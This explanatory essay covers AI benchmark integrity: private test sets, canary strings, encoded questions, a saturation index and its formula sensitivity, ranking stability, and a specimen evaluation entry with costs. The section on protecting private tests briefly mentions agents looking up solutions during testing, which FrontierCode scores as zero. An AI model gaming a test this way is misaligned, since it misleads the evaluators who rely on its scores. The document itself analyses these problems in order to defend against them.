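Never publishing the test questions removes the easiest way for them to get into training data. But testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to its developer's servers. Al-Lawati and colleagues point out that this can expose the questions, and that most developers of closed models won't share the weights instead. They also expect private testing to cost open-source developers more and to limit how often anyone can test.

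Outsiders can't check private questions for wrong answers or unfair requirements, and OpenAI's audits of coding tests found many such faults. Artificial Analysis publishes sample sets for AA-Briefcase and AA-Omniscience, so outsiders can see what the questions look like, but they still can't tell whether the hidden ones are sound.

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's test of very hard mathematics, shows that a "private" benchmark can still be shared with a model developer. OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to much of it. According to a summary of a 2025 conference talk by AI Engineer, OpenAI would receive the problems but not the solutions for one held-out part. OpenAI reportedly agreed verbally not to train on the data. Access is not evidence of training. But even if it keeps the agreement, a funder that can study the questions and announce its own score first has an advantage, because it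 can see which skills the test requires. A useful "private" label would therefore name everyone who has seen the questions and the solutions.

Private tests also need protection while agents are taking them. AA-Briefcase gives agents no internet access. FrontierCode uses a program to scan each agent's steps for signs that the agent looked up the solution, and any attempt with such signs scores zero.

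### Marker strings and encoded questions

Some benchmarks include a long random code, often called a canary string, in every test file. Developers can search their training data for the code and delete any document that contains it. An evaluator can also give a model the first half of the code and see whether it produces the rest.

A marker code works only if the developer searches the training data for it and the code stays with the questions. Someone who copies a question into a forum post usually doesn't copy the code. A search for a marker would probably have missed the GPQA questions in the training data of Soofi S. A model that completes the code has seen it, but perhaps on a page that doesn't include the test.

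In May 2026, Al-Lawati and colleagues proposed publishing the questions in a form that models can answer but not learn from. When a model reads a prompt, it computes two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for each token in each layer and stores them in the KV cache. To begin an answer, it needs only this cache and the last token's numbers from the next-to-last layer. Ordinary training needs the tokens themselves, so the proposal is to release the stored numbers and the correct answers but not the text of the questions.

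The encoded dataset would need to be impractical to turn back into the original text, and a model should give about the same answers to it as to the text. Evaluators would also need to be able to convert it for other models, because each model represents text with its own internal numbers. A benchmark's authors would encode the questions with one widely used "anchor" model, and evaluators would compute a conversion from that model to the one they want to test.

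The idea could stop accidental leaks, since a program that collects web text would find no readable text, but it offers much less protection against a determined developer. Al-Lawati and colleagues mainly discuss attacks that calculate the text from the stored numbers, but these work less well on many current designs. A developer could more simply ask a model to repeat the question. A model that understands a question well enough to answer it can probably do so, and ordinary solutions often restate the problem. A developer could also train a model to produce the published answers directly from the stored numbers.

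Translation may create a new bias between model families. It works best between models with similar designs, so the test could favour models that resemble the anchor. For commercial services that accept only text, the developers would have to run the test themselves. The method also doesn't suit agents, whose actions change what they see next.

Storage is a smaller obstacle. With Llama 2 7B as the anchor, 1,000 questions of 100 tokens each would take 50 GB. Keeping 12% of the cache reduces this to 6 GB without hurting performance, according to work that Al-Lawati and colleagues cite. Keeping 0.7% reduces it to 350 MB with a "subtle" effect, which might still be as large as the gap between models ranked next to each other. Al-Lawati and colleagues report no test of the complete method, so nobody yet knows whether encoded questions would rank models in the same order as the originals.

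### Do private tests stay useful for longer?

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied how benchmarks lose their ability to separate the best models, which they call saturation. They selected 60 text benchmarks, mostly from developers' reports and widely cited papers, and recorded 14 properties of each, such as its age, size and language. They then calculated a saturation index from the scores of the top five models:

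S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n ).

Here s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best scores and n is the number of questions. The index is 1 if the two scores are equal and approaches 0 as they move apart. Akhtar and colleagues count a benchmark as saturated if S is at least 0.7, and 29 of the 60 met that threshold. Results were similar for the 56 public benchmarks and the four private ones, with no statistically meaningful difference.

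Four private benchmarks are too few to show that privacy makes no difference. If two of the four were saturated, a 95% interval for the share of all private benchmarks that are saturated would run from 15% to 85%. Private tests could therefore take much more or much less time to saturate than public ones.

It is also weak evidence about leakage, because top scores will bunch together even on a private test if models become good enough to solve nearly every question. A leak can also lower the index. If five models are equally good and only one has memorised some answers, its lead makes the benchmark look less saturated. Keeping a test private could therefore prevent leaks from inflating scores, even if the best models still score about the same. A score of 95% on a well-protected private test is good evidence of ability, while the same score on an old public test might partly reflect memorised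 answers.

The count of 29 depends heavily on the formula, which divides by √n where the usual standard error would have n. Suppose the best model scores 92% on a 500-question test and the fifth-best scores 89%. The formula gives 0.89, which is high saturation, but with n in place of √n it would give 0.07, which is low. When Akhtar and colleagues made this change, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in their original category, out of five. The ranking of the benchmarks changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92.

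The formula also partly produces one of the main findings, that larger tests are less saturated. If the two scores stay the same but the test has 8,000 questions, the index falls from 0.89 to 0.63. More questions do make it easier to separate models, but this can be shown without studying real leaderboards.

Age was the other consistent predictor of saturation when the researchers analysed all the properties together. When they compared benchmarks by age alone, 42.9% of those from the past two years were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but the trend was not statistically significant. Among tests of similar age, those written by experts were less saturated. Akhtar and colleagues recommend larger tests, regular updates, published uncertainty estimates and rules set in advance for retiring a benchmark. These recommendations are sensible whatever the exact number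 of saturated tests.

### When a ranking can be right though the scores are wrong

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". The Quanta Magazine interview *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) presents his view that they are fundamentally broken but can be fixed, a case he develops in a book (Hardt, 2025). According to statistical theory, researchers should lock a test set away, but they put theirs online and competed on them for years, and the field still made progress.

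Hardt argues in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems) that image-recognition models kept the same ranking across datasets, even though their accuracies usually changed. Researchers tested this with ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images that matched ImageNet only in size. They trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

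In such an experiment, every design learns from the same data. A harder test or some wrong labels may lower all the scores, but they don't help one design much more than another. Language models, however, are trained on different data, and outsiders often don't know what was in it. One model may have been trained on far more questions of the type in a test, so its higher rank may reflect that training and not general ability.

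Hardt's remedy is to fine-tune every model on the same examples before the test. This removes some of the advantage that a model like Olmo 3 gains from training on one type of question. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a version that uses reinforcement learning and needs no separate training examples. Before this training, models ranked quite differently on GSM8K and MathQA, two tests of mathematical word problems, but afterwards the two rankings agreed much better.

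Agreement between two tests doesn't prove that the ranking is right, because the training may suit some models better. Shao and colleagues found that a related method, which rewards a model for its most common answer, improved Qwen models but few others. Evaluators also can't freely fine-tune most closed models. And while the method helps researchers compare models' potential, someone choosing a model to use today needs to know how well it works as released, including whatever it gained from practice.

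A ranking is most trustworthy when the lead is too large to be plausibly due to chance and appears again on a test with different questions and different weaknesses. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's lead over Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is an example, and it held on newer tests as well as on MATH-500.

Rankings that combine many tests have a further problem, which Hardt compares to voting: adding models can reverse the order of those already ranked. Suppose model A beats model B on two of three tests, and the leaderboard averages their ranks. A leads with an average of 1.33 to B's 1.67. If two more models are added that are worse than B on every test but better than A on the third, A drops to fourth on that test and its average becomes 2.0. B stays at 1.67 and takes the lead.

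An index that averages scores, such as Artificial Analysis's, mostly avoids this effect. AA-Briefcase could reintroduce the effect because its scores come partly from comparisons between models, but Artificial Analysis freezes each model's contribution when the model joins the index. The models' ranking can still depend on which tests the index includes and how it weights them.

### A specimen entry and what it costs

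The entry below is for an invented model on an invented test of 120 problems. It contains what a reader would need to judge the score or repeat the test.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | Example-7B, weights released on September 3, 2026, run in BF16 |
| Test | 120 problems, version 1, October 2026; all 120 scored |
| Decoding settings | Temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95, as the developer recommends; chosen before the first run |
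| Token limit | 32,768 per answer; 2% of answers reached it |
| Runs | 8, with seeds 1 to 8 |
| Accuracy (avg@8) | 60.0% |
| 95% interval for these problems | 58.3% to 61.7% |
| 95% interval for similar new problems | 52.4% to 67.6% |
| Harness | Name and exact version, with a link to the prompt, the code that reads answers, and all scored answers |
| Leakage check | Authors wrote the problems after the weights came out; a web search found no close copies |
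| Tested by | An independent group with no funding from the developer |

The intervals assume a standard deviation of 2.4 points between runs. If each answer takes 15,000 tokens and a million tokens cost $10, one run costs $18 and eight cost $144. Going from one run to eight narrows the interval for these problems from ±4.7 points to ±1.7, but the interval for similar new problems only from ±8.8 to ±7.6. Another eight runs would double the cost to $288 and narrow the interval for new problems by a further 0.1 points on either side.

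Collecting the 960 answers from 960 different problems would narrow the interval far more, to 3.1 points on either side. But someone would have to write and check 840 more problems, which at an hour each would take 840 hours of expert work, compared with $126 for the repeated runs. Repeating runs is the cheaper way to get a precise score on an existing test.

A model makes 6,402 attempts for the full Artificial Analysis index, including all 70 CritPt problems. With one run per question, it would make 5,186, so the repeats add 23% more attempts. They probably add more than 23% to the cost, because many of them are agent tasks that can run for hundreds of steps. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports an average cost per task for each model, which combines these long tasks with short factual questions. Separate costs for each test would let other evaluators work out how many runs they can afford.
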